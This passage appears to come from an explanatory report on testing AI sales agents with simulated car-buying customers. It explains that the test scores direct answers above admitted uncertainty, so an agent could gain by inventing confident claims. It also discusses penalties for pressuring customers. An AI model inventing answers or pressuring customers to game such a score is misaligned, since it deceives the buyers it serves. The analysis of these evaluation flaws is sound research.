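In the final test, the simulated customers were instructed to raise their willingness by 0.05 when the seller gave a direct, concrete answer. When the seller admitted uncertainty and offered to check, they were to raise it by only 0.01 and lower their patience slightly. A customer who can't see the car's record can't tell whether a concrete answer is true or invented, so the test favours confident sellers. These instructions weren't used in training, where a different model played the customer.

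The same instructions penalised pressure. Willingness fell by 0.12 if the seller kept asking for the contact after a clear refusal, and trust fell by 0.15 for exaggerated guarantees or manufactured urgency. Customers' patience rose by about 0.26 on average in calls with the IB-RL agents and by less than 0.09 with the fine-tuned ones. That suggests the trained sellers were not simply wearing customers down, though patience also rises when a seller is brief. The effect of the reward on pressure is unmeasured. The simulator recorded which of these rules applied at every turn, so the researchers could count pushes after a refusal before and after training without making new calls, but they have not published those counts.
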